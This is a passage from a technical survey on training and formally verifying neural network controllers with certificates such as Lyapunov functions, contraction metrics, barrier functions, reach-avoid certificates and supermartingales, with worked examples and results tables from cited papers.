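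*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) trains a policy in the same way, but its certificate is a contraction metric. This is a measure of distance, possibly varying with the state, under which any two trajectories approach each other at least as fast as $e^{-ct}$ for some $c > 0$. Proving this requires showing that the symmetric part of a certain $n \times n$ matrix never has a positive eigenvalue. Bound propagation gives an interval for each entry of the matrix. Checking every combination of endpoints would take $2^{n^2}$ matrices, but a known theorem reduces the number to $2^n$. For a quadrotor with ten state variables, that is 1,024 matrices instead of more than $10^{30}$.

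The verifier's bound also depends on how the condition is written. In a one-variable example, two algebraically equal expressions gave upper bounds of 1.5 and 0 over the same intervals, and only the bound of 0 proves contraction.

Training began on a region 1% as wide as the final one and widened it by another 1% each time the loss reached zero. The run took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. The final region includes roll and pitch angles up to 22.5 degrees. At each size, dividing the region into 100 boxes along only these two angles was enough. The accelerations in this model depend only on the thrust and the two angles, which helps explain why ten variables were manageable.

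The proof does not show that the region is forward invariant, so the guarantee applies only while trajectories stay in the region. In simulation, some trajectories left it and later returned. The method also places no limits on the control inputs.

For some systems, exact bounds take almost no computation. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, consider monotone systems, in which raising one state variable never lowers any variable at the next step. Many traffic models have this property. If the barrier function also never decreases when a variable rises, its largest value one step after starting anywhere in a box is reached from the box's upper corner, so a single evaluation gives the exact bound. They certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables. A stabilised pendulum is not monotone, because a larger tilt must produce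 a stronger push back, which lowers the angular velocity.

### Whether the loop disappears

CT-BaB gives the learner gradients of the verifier's bounds over boxes, in addition to single states. It still alternates between training and checking. If the final verification fails, Shi and colleagues suggest training further and verifying again. They also expect that verification may remain infeasible for systems with too many state variables.

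Methods that use zero loss as the proof have no separate verifier, but they compute verification bounds at every training step. If the loss stops above zero, the condition may be false or the bounds may be too loose. A counterexample shows that the condition is false for the current candidate, which is a good reason to keep searching for counterexamples during certified training, as Shi and colleagues do and Li and colleagues recommend.

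Some work still trains on counterexamples alone. Ledesma Martin and Pauli cite CT-BaB but use this older loop. Their pendulum runs took only a few minutes, so certified training could save little time. It can save far more on the quadrotor with lidar, where the final check took nearly all of the baseline's time.

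## When the loop does not finish

An unsuccessful run usually ends because it reaches a limit on time or rounds. Abate and colleagues, for example, stopped after 100 rounds and gave the solver at most 30 seconds per check. Reaching a limit proves nothing about the closed loop, because the last candidate may be false or may be a correct certificate that the verifier had not finished checking.

### Four possible causes

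The loop may not finish because the property itself is false. For example, trajectories of the closed-loop system $\dot x = -x + x^3$ converge to 0 from every start between $-1$ and $1$. No amount of training can find a $V$ that decreases at every nonzero state between $-1.2$ and $1.2$, because the state does not move at $x = 1$, so $\dot V = V'(1)\cdot 0 = 0$ there for every $V$. Confirming this cause requires finding a trajectory that does not converge to 0, such as a second equilibrium or a cycle.

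Stability near the equilibrium can sometimes be tested exactly. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* considers ReLU policies and dynamics that are linear plus a constant on each of several regions. If the equilibrium lies inside one linear piece of the closed loop, the next state near it is exactly $Ax$ for some matrix $A$. The equilibrium is then asymptotically stable exactly when every eigenvalue of $A$ has magnitude below 1. In one of the paper's examples, the largest magnitude is 0.54, so the equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

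The loop may also fail to finish because no function in the chosen class proves the property, even though the property is true. The one-dimensional example, in which a positive $x$ moves to $-1.5x$ and a negative $x$ to $-0.5x$, is stable, but no quadratic $V = px^2$ can show it. At $x = 1$, $V$ rises from $p$ to $2.25p$ for every positive $p$, so this single state rules out the whole class. The evidence is usually less clear, because failed training runs can only suggest that a class is too small. Kranzlmüller and colleagues tried a network with a single linear layer from ten random starts per benchmark and concluded that it was not expressive enough for complex systems. They also found that the network needed depends more on the dynamics than on the number of state variables.

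The class may also contain a certificate that gradient training misses. On the disc of radius 100, Abate and colleagues report a timeout for a network with hidden layers of five and two squaring units. This network can represent $V^2$, where $V = x^2 + 2500y^2$, because the first layer can compute $x^2$ and $y^2$ and the second can square their weighted sum. $V$ is a certificate on the disc, and so is $V^2$, because its rate of change is $2V\dot V$. The class was therefore large enough, although the solver's time limit may have contributed to the failure. Training is more clearly at fault when the same class and verifier succeed from a different random start.

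Finally, the candidate may be correct while the verifier times out or raises a false alarm, as dReal can near the equilibrium. One can evaluate the inequality at the returned state to see whether the violation is real, or freeze the candidate and check it again with more time or tighter bounds. Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, rechecked frozen candidates for a model of two connected generators. On the middle one of three regions, none of 20 candidates passed when the verifier could examine at most 8,191 boxes, but two passed when the limit was raised to 65,535. Most of the others reached the larger limit too, so it is still unknown whether they are valid.

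### What converse theorems guarantee

Converse Lyapunov theorems show that a Lyapunov function exists when a system is stable. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan cite Sontag's result that a control Lyapunov function, possibly nonsmooth, exists whenever some controller can make the equilibrium asymptotically stable. Peet's theorem on polynomial Lyapunov functions covers systems that converge exponentially, and later work extends it to some systems that converge more slowly. But these theorems give no limit on the polynomial's degree, and raising the degree until the search succeeds may take far too much computation. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan add that a suitable polynomial may exist even if a sum-of-squares program cannot verify it.

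The situation is similar for neural networks. Suppose a smooth $V$ satisfies the inequalities with some margin everywhere outside a small ball around the equilibrium. A large enough smooth network can approximate $V$ and its gradient closely enough that the inequalities still hold, so the network is a valid certificate there. The argument doesn't say how large the network must be, so if 16 hidden units fail, 64 might still be enough. The argument also requires the region to lie inside the region of attraction. For random systems, Abate says work is ongoing towards complete proof rules, under which a certificate would always exist when the property is true.

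### Why the rounds may never end

Each counterexample rules out the current candidate, but it may rule out very few others. The system $\dot x = -x + xy$, $\dot y = -y$ shows how this can go on forever. On the disc of radius 100, let the candidate be $V = x^2 + cy^2$ with one unknown coefficient $c$. Its rate of change is $2x^2(y-1) - 2cy^2$, so a state with $y > 1$ requires

$$c > \frac{x^2(y-1)}{y^2}.$$

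The largest value of the right side on the disc is about 2,499, and any larger $c$ gives a certificate. Suppose the learner starts at $c = 1{,}000$ and raises $c$ just enough to repair each counterexample. If the verifier always returns a state that requires about half of the missing increase, the gap halves in every round but never closes. After ten rounds $c$ is about 2,497.5, and the candidate is still not a certificate, even though every counterexample was genuine and the learner satisfied every stored condition.

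A neural learner may not even remove the violations at the states it has already stored. It minimises an average loss over all of them, and if gradient descent stops before the loss reaches zero, some known violations remain. Among 500 stored states, one new counterexample has only 0.2% of the weight in that average. Changing the network's parameters to repair it can also change $V$ elsewhere and bring back an older violation. A good starting point makes these problems less frequent, but Li and colleagues list the need for one among the loop's main disadvantages. Abate and colleagues warn that the loop can take unreasonably many rounds, or infinitely many.

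### Proposing the centre of what remains

The number of rounds is limited if the inequalities at each known state are linear in the certificate's parameters and the learner chooses its proposals well. In the example above, suppose that $c$ lies between 0 and 3,000 and the learner first proposes the midpoint, 1,500. Any counterexample rules out every $c$ up to at least 1,500, so the next midpoint is at least 2,250. If that fails, the third is at least 2,625, which is valid, so the search needs at most three proposals, whichever counterexamples the verifier returns.

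With $r$ parameters, each counterexample cuts the set of remaining candidates with a plane. If the rejected candidate was close to an edge of the set, the cut may remove very little. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan therefore propose that each candidate be the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set. By a known theorem, each round then removes at least a fraction $1/r$ of the set's volume. Choosing the centre of gravity would remove at least 36% for any $r$, but finding that point takes a great deal of computation.

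The volume can keep shrinking without reaching zero, so the guarantee also needs a margin. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan look only for parameters that would still satisfy the conditions after any change smaller than $\delta$. Such parameters are the centre of a ball of radius $\delta$ inside the remaining set. In each round the volume of the largest inscribed ellipsoid falls to at most $8/9$ of its previous value. Once it is below the volume of the ball, no solution with the required margin can remain. If every parameter starts between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$, this happens within

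$$\frac{r\,\ln(\Delta/\delta)}{\ln(9/8)}$$

rounds. With $\Delta/\delta = 1{,}000$, the limit is about 590 rounds for ten parameters and 5,900 for a hundred.

If the search reaches this limit, it proves something weaker than the nonexistence of a certificate. A function with a smaller margin may still work, and so may one that decreases under inputs other than those the demonstrator supplied. A verifier that uses a convex relaxation can also reject correct functions, so failure is then even weaker evidence that the class contains no certificate.

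*Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* applies the idea to a fixed neural policy, which removes the need for a demonstrator. The certificate is $V(x) = x^\top P x$, and its change in one step,

$$(x^+)^\top P x^+ - x^\top P x,$$

is linear in $P$ once $x$ and the next state $x^+$ are known. The learner proposes the analytic centre of the remaining matrices, which is the point that maximises the product of the distances to the constraints, suitably defined for matrices. A mixed-integer quadratic program then finds the state with the worst violation.

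If the valid matrices include a ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the loop ends after $O(n^3/\varepsilon^2)$ checks, where $n$ is the number of state variables. If no valid matrix exists, the loop may run forever. But if the set of remaining candidate matrices becomes empty, this proves that no quadratic certificate exists for the chosen region.

When quadratic functions of the current state fail, the method can use a quadratic function of the current and next states together, which is piecewise quadratic in $x$ but still linear in its parameters. For the one-dimensional example, the first proposal would be $\tfrac12\big(x^2 + (x^+)^2\big)$. It falls from 1.625 to 1.406 in the step from $x = 1$, and from 0.625 to 0.406 in the step from $x = -1$. Multiplying $x$ by a positive number multiplies all later states by the same number, so this certificate is valid at every nonzero state.

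The paper tested both classes on two systems with two state variables each, using ReLU policies trained to imitate a predictive controller. For each class, it looked for the largest region on which the loop found a certificate, measuring size as a fraction of a reference region's width.

| System | Certificate | Fraction of reference width | Rounds | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | quadratic | 0.89 | 10 | 9.8 s |
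| Double integrator | piecewise quadratic | 1.00 | 5 | 51 s |
| Pendulum beside an elastic wall | quadratic | 0.81 | 10 | 9.9 s |
| Pendulum beside an elastic wall | piecewise quadratic | 1.00 | 9 | 124 s |

The larger class did not need more rounds, but each check took longer because the verifier had to follow the closed loop for two steps. The theorems limit only the number of rounds, and a single check can still take exponential time. They could apply to a network with frozen hidden layers, because its output is linear in the last layer's weights, but they do not cover networks with trained hidden layers.

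### Zero training loss without a proof

Even when a neural learner satisfies its training conditions everywhere, the verifier may demand more. Preciado analyses this for contraction metrics, under which trajectories approach each other exponentially fast. Such a metric assigns a positive definite matrix $M(x)$ to each state, and a small displacement $v$ then has squared length $v^\top M(x)v$. If $A(x)$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of the closed loop's rate of change, the metric proves contraction at rate $\lambda$ if

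$$C(x) = \dot M + A^\top M + MA + 2\lambda M$$

has no positive eigenvalue at any state in the region. Here $\dot M$ is the rate at which $M$ changes along the trajectory. Let $g(x)$ be the largest eigenvalue of $C(x)$, so the requirement is $g(x) \le 0$.

The verifier evaluates $g$ on a grid. If every state lies within $\tau$ of a grid point and $g$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then $g \le -L\tau$ at every grid point guarantees $g \le 0$ at every state. The learner minimises the average of $\max(0, g(x)+\varepsilon)$ over its training states.

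Suppose that $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $L\tau = 0.1$, and the largest value of $g$ is $-0.08$, both on the grid and over all states. The metric is valid, but the verifier rejects it because $-0.08$ is above the required $-L\tau = -0.1$. The training loss is already zero at every state, so training on the states that the verifier returns gives the learner no gradient to follow, and the loop stalls.

To fix this, Preciado couples the two margins. After each rejection, the learner's margin becomes the larger of its original value and $1.3L\tau$. In the example it rises to 0.13, so the loss is positive again. But the learner could then reduce the loss by multiplying $M$ by 1.625. This lowers the worst value of $g$ to $-0.13$ but raises $L\tau$ to 0.1625, so the verifier rejects the metric again. If this repeats, $M$ grows without limit and $g$ never reaches more than 80% of the required margin. Dividing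 $g$ by the trace of $M$, the sum of its diagonal entries, prevents this because the ratio does not change when $M$ is scaled. Preciado proves that the endless scaling is possible but not that gradient descent produces it, and the proof does not apply to the class of metrics in the main experiments.

Those experiments used the system $\dot x_1 = -x_1$, $\dot x_2 = -x_2 + x_1^2$ on the box $[-2,2]^2$, with 20 random seeds and at most 12 rounds of retraining. All runs in the table divided $g$ by the trace. "Diverged" means $L$ grew more than a hundredfold.

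| Grid points per axis | Learner's margin | Certified | Stalled | Diverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121 | fixed | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| 121 | coupled | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 2,001 | fixed | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,001 | coupled | 19 | 0 | 1 |

On the coarse grid, runs with coupling diverged instead of stalling. $L$ grew by a factor of up to 9.9 million even though scaling could no longer help, because training changed the metric's shape in ways that made $g$ vary faster. The finer grid solved the problem, and coupling gave no advantage there. All 20 runs on the fine grid also succeeded without division by the trace, with either margin. The results support Preciado's suggestion to refine the check for a rejected candidate before retraining it.

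Preciado also proves that the loop must end if the learner can always satisfy a large enough fixed margin at every stored state. Each rejection then adds a new grid point, so there are at most as many rounds as grid points. For the fine grid, this limit is about four million rounds. Gradient descent also does not guarantee that the learner will satisfy the margin at every stored state.

Another test represented the metric with a small neural network and checked it using 8,001 grid points per axis. The loop certified a metric in 13 of 20 runs, but only one of those 13 metrics also passed with 2,001 points per axis. The other 12 were valid metrics that the coarser check rejected.

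The polynomial system did not need a metric that varies with the state. For the constant matrix $M = \mathrm{diag}(12, 1)$ and $\lambda = 0.4$,

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} -14.4 & 2x_1 \\ 2x_1 & -1.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its diagonal entries are negative and its determinant, $17.28 - 4x_1^2$, is at least 1.28 on the box, so both eigenvalues are negative there. This metric belongs to the class that the learner searched, and it is good enough even for the coarse grid. After division by the trace, its worst value is $-0.0063$, and the bound on $L$ computed from the entries of $C$ requires only $-0.0051$. But training required a margin of at least 0.05, so the learner would have treated this valid certificate as a violation and moved away from it.

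## Certificates for staying safe and reaching a goal

A Lyapunov function proves that trajectories converge to an equilibrium, but many tasks require proof that the system stays safe or reaches a goal. A drone must not hit a tree, and a spacecraft must reach its docking port without exceeding a speed limit. A barrier function proves that the closed loop never becomes unsafe. A certificate that also proves the loop reaches a goal must decrease along each trajectory until it gets there.

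### Why a trajectory cannot cross a barrier

In the form that Edwards and colleagues use for continuous time, a barrier function $B$ is a differentiable function with

$$B(x) \le 0 \ \text{ at every starting state}, \qquad B(x) > 0 \ \text{ at every unsafe state},$$

$$\nabla B(x)\cdot f(x,\pi(x)) < 0 \ \text{ at every state where } B(x) = 0.$$

Suppose a trajectory went from a starting state to an unsafe one. $B$ would rise continuously from zero or below to a positive value, so there would be a last moment with $B = 0$, after which $B$ stayed positive until the trajectory reached the unsafe state. But $B$ is decreasing at that moment, so it must be negative immediately afterwards. This contradiction rules out unsafe trajectories of any duration.

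As an example, the closed loop $\dot x = -x + x^3$ starts between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, and states 0.9 or more from zero are unsafe. The function $B = x^2 - 0.5$ is negative on the starting states and positive on the unsafe ones. It is zero only at $x = \pm 0.707$, where its rate of change is $-0.5$, so the proof only has to check the dynamics at those two states. A Lyapunov function would have to decrease throughout the region, including near the equilibrium, where its rate of decrease approaches zero. A barrier usually avoids this difficulty because its boundary lies well away from the equilibrium.

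The inequality must be strict, because allowing equality would permit false proofs of safety. Let $\dot x = 1$, with starts between $-2$ and $-1$ and unsafe states between 1 and 2. Every trajectory becomes unsafe, yet $B = x^3$ has the right signs and its rate of change at $x = 0$ is exactly zero. The condition $\dot B \le -\gamma B$ from the first section can allow equality because it also applies on both sides of the boundary, where $x^3$ fails it. However, the strict inequality also excludes some safe systems. Edwards and colleagues say that a barrier of their form exists for every safe system, but $\dot x = 0$ is an exception. Nothing moves, so the system is safe, but $\dot B$ is zero everywhere and no $B$ can satisfy the strict inequality at its boundary.

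In discrete time, a trajectory can jump over the boundary, so the third condition becomes $B(x^+) \le 0$ whenever $B(x) \le 0$, and the verifier has to check it on the whole set where $B \le 0$. In either form, the conditions are inequalities over sets of states, so the verifiers described earlier can check them. Fossil checks them with SMT solvers, and Kranzlmüller and colleagues build them into the training loss.

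### A safe input is not a safe policy

Much of the work on neural barriers verifies a control barrier function, which proves less about the policy because its condition does not involve the policy. The condition is that, at every state on the boundary, at least one allowed input makes $B$ decrease.

For example, let $\dot x = x + u$ with inputs between $-1$ and 1, and let $B = x^2 - 0.25$. At $x = 0.5$ the input $-1$ pushes the state back, and at $x = -0.5$ the input 1 does the same, so $B$ is a valid control barrier function. But the policy $u = -0.5x$ gives $\dot x = 0.5x$, and every trajectory except the one at zero eventually crosses the boundary. Because the inputs are limited, no control barrier function can have its boundary at $x = 2$, where the state moves outwards at a speed of at least 1 whatever the input.

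Engineers usually turn a control barrier function into a guarantee by adding a safety filter. At each moment, the filter replaces the policy's output with the nearest allowed input that satisfies the barrier condition. The guarantee then covers the policy and filter together, not the policy alone.

*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) describes a barrier that is valid as a control barrier function but invalid for the controller used in training. The system is a small aircraft that has to avoid a tree trunk. The barrier passed the paper's own check, but the solver dReal rejected it when it was combined with that controller. At the counterexample, the barrier's value was only 0.0033 from the threshold. With no steering input, the value would have moved away from the threshold at a rate of 0.0095, but the controller's input moved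 it towards the threshold at a rate of 1.30. This doesn't prove that the aircraft would hit the tree, since a trajectory can cross the barrier's boundary without reaching an unsafe state.

### Reaching a goal in a bounded number of steps

A barrier cannot show that a spacecraft ever docks, because a spacecraft that hovers forever is also safe. A reach-while-avoid certificate proves both properties for a discrete-time closed loop. It is a function $V$ with numbers $\alpha > \beta$ and $\varepsilon > 0$ such that

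$$V(x) \le \beta \ \text{ at every starting state}, \qquad V(x) \ge \alpha \ \text{ at every unsafe state},$$

$$V(x) - V(x^+) \ge \varepsilon \ \text{ at every state outside the goal with } V(x) \le \beta.$$

Consider a trajectory that has not reached the goal after $t$ steps. Each step lowered $V$ by at least $\varepsilon$, so $V(x(t)) \le \beta - t\varepsilon$. This is at most $\beta$, and unsafe states have values of at least $\alpha$, so the trajectory has not been unsafe. If $V$ is never below some number $\psi$, then also $\beta - t\varepsilon \ge \psi$, which gives

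$$t \le \frac{\beta - \psi}{\varepsilon}.$$

The trajectory must therefore reach the goal after at most about this many steps.

For the closed loop $x^+ = 0.5x$, let the goal be $|x| \le 1$ and the initial states be $|x| \le 8$. Outside the goal, $V = |x|$ is above 1 and falls by more than 0.5 at each step. With $\beta = 8$, the bound is $(8-1)/0.5 = 14$ steps, although a trajectory from 8 reaches the goal in three. A fixed decrease is possible here because the goal is an interval around 0. If the goal were only the point 0, the decrease would shrink to zero as the state approached it.

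No condition applies to the step after a goal state, so the guarantee ends once the system reaches the goal. A trajectory could pass through the goal and become unsafe later. This is usually acceptable for docking, because the manoeuvre is over by then.

### Docking a spacecraft

In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues applied these conditions to a published reinforcement learning benchmark in which a 12 kg spacecraft, moving in two dimensions, has to dock with another. Its state is two position coordinates and two velocities, and its thrusters produce up to 1 newton in each direction. The speed limit is 0.2 metres per second at the target and rises slightly with distance, to about 0.22 at 10 metres. The unsafe states are those above the speed limit and those more than 1 metre outside the starting box.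 The goal is a square with 0.7-metre sides around the target.

Simulations showed that docking was easier to learn than safety. Seven policies of different sizes each flew 4,000 approaches. All but the smallest docked in at least 99% of them, but the share of safe approaches ranged from 5% to 100% and did not rise steadily with network size.

Docking typically took 50 to 60 steps, so a direct proof would have to examine 50 or more copies of the policy in sequence. Attempts at proof by induction over a few steps also failed, because they kept producing counterexamples where the spacecraft had to make elaborate manoeuvres near the target. Dividing the states into grid cells failed too, because the movement of nearly stationary spacecraft was hard to predict, which created cycles in the graph even when the policy always docked.

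Mandal and colleagues therefore trained a certificate in a counterexample-guided loop. They first trained a policy by reinforcement learning, then trained it further together with $V$ until the loss was zero. Marabou, an existing neural network verifier, searched for violations. It requires piecewise linear functions. The policy and certificate were ReLU networks and the spacecraft's equations of motion are linear, so both met this requirement. The speed limit is curved, so Mandal and colleagues replaced it with a slightly stricter piecewise linear limit, which keeps the proof sound.

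Their first improvement, called filtering, fixes the value of $V$ on the goal and unsafe sets. Before evaluating the network, a program checks the state and returns $-10$ if it is in the goal or 1.2 if it is unsafe. With $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha$ just above it, the condition on unsafe states then holds automatically. Filtering also helps with the decrease condition. An untrained network may assign high values to some goal states, so a step into the goal could increase $V$. With filtering, such a step always lowers $V$.

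Composition handles larger starting boxes by dividing the approach into stages. The first policy brings the spacecraft from a small box to the docking square. The second starts from a larger box and aims for the set of states where the first certificate is at most $\beta$, where the first policy takes over. Each new certificate only has to decrease until the spacecraft reaches the region that the previous one covers. The verifier must include the previous certificate's network in each check, but not the older ones.

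The table shows how many of five runs succeeded within 12 hours and the average time of the successful runs. For composition, it shows the results for the version with the lowest average time.

| Starting box | Unfiltered | Filtered | Filtered and composed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 m | 1 of 5, 3.0 h | 5 of 5, 1.4 h | not needed |
| ±2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, 1.9 h | not needed |
| ±3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5, 1.8 h | 5 of 5, 2.6 h, two stages |
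| ±4 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, 1.8 h, two stages |
| ±5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, 2.7 h, three stages |
| ±11 m | not tried | not tried | 5 of 5, 7.7 h, five stages |

The success rates for composition cover only the last stage, and the times include only the fastest run of each earlier stage. For example, the five-stage certificate starts from a ±3 metre stage that succeeded in two of five runs. Composition still extended the method beyond 3 metres, where no single certificate worked.

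The proof covers a much easier task than the original benchmark, in which the spacecraft starts up to 150 metres away. In the verified task, the spacecraft also starts at rest, so the starting set has only two dimensions. To make verification feasible, Mandal and colleagues reduced the policy's hidden layers from 256 units to 20, replaced tanh with ReLU and removed two nonlinear measurements from its inputs. The loop then changed the policy again. The method therefore uses reinforcement learning to help produce a verified policy, rather than certifying whatever policy reinforcement learning produces.

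The certificate also gives no useful bound on the number of steps needed to reach the goal. The experiments used $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$. If $V$ is never below $-10$, the bound is $11/10^{-7}$, or 110 million steps, compared with the 50 to 60 steps seen in simulation. A larger $\varepsilon$ would give a tighter bound, but the decrease condition would be harder to satisfy.

### Exact checks along the boundary

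The gradient of a ReLU barrier is constant on each linear piece, and Zhang and colleagues use this to simplify the boundary condition. Only the pieces that meet the boundary $B = 0$ matter, and these are usually a small fraction of the total.

The method first divides the region into boxes and uses bound propagation to discard those that cannot contain a boundary state. In each remaining box, it lists the possible combinations of active and inactive units and uses linear programs to remove those that never occur on the boundary. For each remaining combination, it then solves an optimisation problem to check whether some boundary state has no safe input. This problem can be a linear program if the dynamics are linear and the input always acts in the same way. Otherwise it is generally nonlinear, and the check is exact only if the solver finds the global optimum.

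It isn't enough to check the pieces separately, because a barrier can fail where they meet. Zhang and colleagues show this with the system

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + u, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_1 + 5x_2$$

and the barrier $B = |x_1| + |x_2| - 1$, whose boundary is a diamond. The input has no limits, so at every state inside one of the four edges some input makes $B$ decrease. At the top corner, $(0,1)$, the edge on the right requires $u \le -5$ and the edge on the left requires $u \ge 5$. No input satisfies both. Whatever the input, $x_2$ increases at a rate of 5 there, so the trajectory leaves the diamond. The method therefore also solves a problem for each place where pieces meet on the boundary.

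| System | State variables | Units in the hidden layers | Pieces on the boundary | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux, a polynomial benchmark | 2 | 1,024 | 548 | 1.8 min |
| Darboux | 2 | 512, 512 | 1,150 | 10 min |
| Aircraft avoiding a tree | 3 | 64 | 1,645 | 21 s |
| Aircraft avoiding a tree | 3 | 64, 64 | 6,545 | 3.3 h |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 6 | 8, 8, 8 | 270 | 1.5 min |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 6 | 32, 32, 32 | 207,405 | 3.9 h |
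| Eight-variable benchmark | 8 | 16 | 37 | 35 s |

On the Darboux system, dReal checked a network with one hidden layer of 32 units in 1.3 seconds but had not finished with 64 units after three hours. The exact method took two seconds, but it is limited by the number of pieces it has to list. For the aircraft with two hidden layers of 64 units, verification took 3.3 hours, and all but 18 seconds of that went to listing the pieces. Zhang and colleagues identify the number of state variables as the most important factor, but the eight-variable result shows that a small network can keep the check short.

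Training can also reduce the number of pieces. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and Qin, 2024) adds a term to the loss that favours barriers with fewer pieces on the boundary. Its verifier also tests approximate versions of the safety conditions, which take less computation, so it doesn't need the exact calculation for every piece. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives another exact condition for ReLU barriers, with an algorithm that can prove a barrier valid and find violations.

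### Linear bounds for smooth barriers

A barrier with tanh units is differentiable everywhere, but it has no linear pieces for a verifier to list. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds the network and its gradient with linear functions, as α,β-CROWN does for Lyapunov functions in continuous time. It also replaces the dynamics with a linear approximation plus a guaranteed bound on its error. The method requires dynamics of the form $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, with a separate lower and upper limit on each input. The best value of each input for the barrier is then always at one of its limits, so the verifier doesn't have to search the values in between.

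The method divides the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) and splits the longest edge of any simplex on which the bounds are inconclusive. Splitting boxes along the coordinate axes works less well because the barrier condition usually depends on several variables. The bounds can also prove that the condition fails throughout a simplex, which gives the learner a whole region of counterexamples.

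The method verified all six test barriers on a graphics card with 6 GB of memory. Two took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, compared with 635 and 1,820 seconds for dReal. dReal timed out on two others, which the new method verified in 25 and 145 seconds. The slower of these had hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units. A network's size is a poor guide to how long the check will take. The hardest barrier took 36 minutes and about three million simplices, although its network had only two layers of 64 units.

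These tests concern control barrier functions, so they don't verify a deployed policy. The same bounds could be used to verify one if the policy were treated as part of the dynamics. Vertovec and colleagues note that bound propagation also handles dynamics given by neural networks.

### Using monotonicity

Alavi and colleagues handle far larger systems because they consider only monotone ones, where raising a state variable never lowers the next state. They also assume that raising a variable never makes an unsafe state safe. A limit on traffic density meets this assumption, for example, because adding cars never brings the density back under the limit.

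Under these two assumptions, a discrete-time system is safe exactly when it has a monotone barrier. The usual barrier argument shows that a system with such a barrier is safe. Conversely, if a system is safe, no state that lies below a reachable state in all variables is unsafe, because otherwise the reachable state would be unsafe too. A function with a low value on the reachable states and all states below them, and a high value elsewhere, is therefore a monotone barrier.

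A monotone barrier can be checked at the corners of each box. If $B$ is above the threshold $\delta$ at the lower corner, it is above $\delta$ in the whole box, and the verifier can skip the box. Otherwise, the upper corner's next state must have $B \le \delta$. For $x^+ = 0.9x$, $B = x$ and $\delta = 5$, the box $[4,6]$ fails because 6 moves to 5.4, but the smaller box $[4.9, 5.1]$ passes because 5.1 moves to 4.59.

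The method took 787 seconds and 13,666 simulator queries on a network of 13,659 oscillators modelled on a power grid. On a population model with two variables, it took 5 seconds, while Fossil took 48. With three or more variables, Fossil did not finish within 12 hours.

The large examples also rely on looking many steps ahead. For a traffic model with only two variables and a one-step condition, the method needed 103,000 boxes. The model with 1,000 variables needed 151,001 simulator queries in total, but its condition covered 50,000 steps. In a monotone system, the trajectory from the upper corner of the starting box, under the largest disturbance, stays above all others from that box. Simulating that one trajectory therefore bounds every trajectory from the box for as long as the simulation runs, and only later behavior needs a further argument.

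For the oscillator networks, Alavi and colleagues trained a monotone policy together with the barrier instead of checking an existing policy. They note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the systems in their main experiments were all monotone already.

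## Certificates when the system is random

Wind gusts and sensor noise make the same policy behave differently from one run to the next. A certificate's inequalities can be required to hold for every possible disturbance, but for many random systems no function satisfies them all. The alternative is a certificate that decreases on average, which proves that the system succeeds with at least a stated probability.

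### Why worst-case conditions fail

Let the next state be $x^+ = f(x,\pi(x),w)$, where $w$ is random noise drawn afresh at each step. If $w$ is Gaussian and adds directly to the state, it can be arbitrarily large, so every step has some chance of moving the system out of any bounded set. Therefore, no bounded set is forward invariant, and no policy can guarantee that the system stays in a bounded safe region.

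Worst-case conditions can also fail when the noise is bounded. Suppose a drone is 3 metres from its landing pad and becomes unsafe at 5 metres. At each step, it moves 1 metre closer with probability 0.95, or a gust pushes it 1 metre farther away with probability 0.05. Two gusts at the start make it unsafe, so no worst-case proof of safety exists, although the drone lands safely in 99.7% of runs. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) adds that worst-case reasoning may count trajectories that have probability zero, such as one in which a gust arrives at every step forever.

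### Decrease on average

A ranking supermartingale proves that the system reaches a goal with probability 1. It is a continuous function $V \ge 0$ such that, for some $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(x^+)\big] \le V(x) - \varepsilon \quad \text{at every state outside the goal},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the noise. Each step before the goal lowers the expected value of $V$ by at least $\varepsilon$, and $V$ cannot become negative. The expected number of steps is therefore at most $V(x(0))/\varepsilon$. Since this is finite, the probability of never arriving is zero.

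For the drone, let $V$ be the distance to the pad. It changes by $-0.95 + 0.05 = -0.9$ metres per step on average, so the expected number of steps from 3 metres is at most $3/0.9$, or about 3.3. This calculation ignores the 5-metre limit, because a ranking supermartingale does not prove that the drone stays within that limit on the way to the pad.

### The probability bound

A reach-avoid supermartingale covers both requirements. It is the random counterpart of the deterministic reach-while-avoid certificate. For a required probability $p < 1$, Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems*, give these conditions on a continuous function $V \ge 0$:

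$$V(x) \le 1 \ \text{ at every starting state}, \qquad V(x) \ge \frac{1}{1-p} \ \text{ at every unsafe state},$$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(x^+)\big] \le V(x) - \varepsilon \ \text{ at every state outside the goal with } V(x) \le \frac{1}{1-p}.$$

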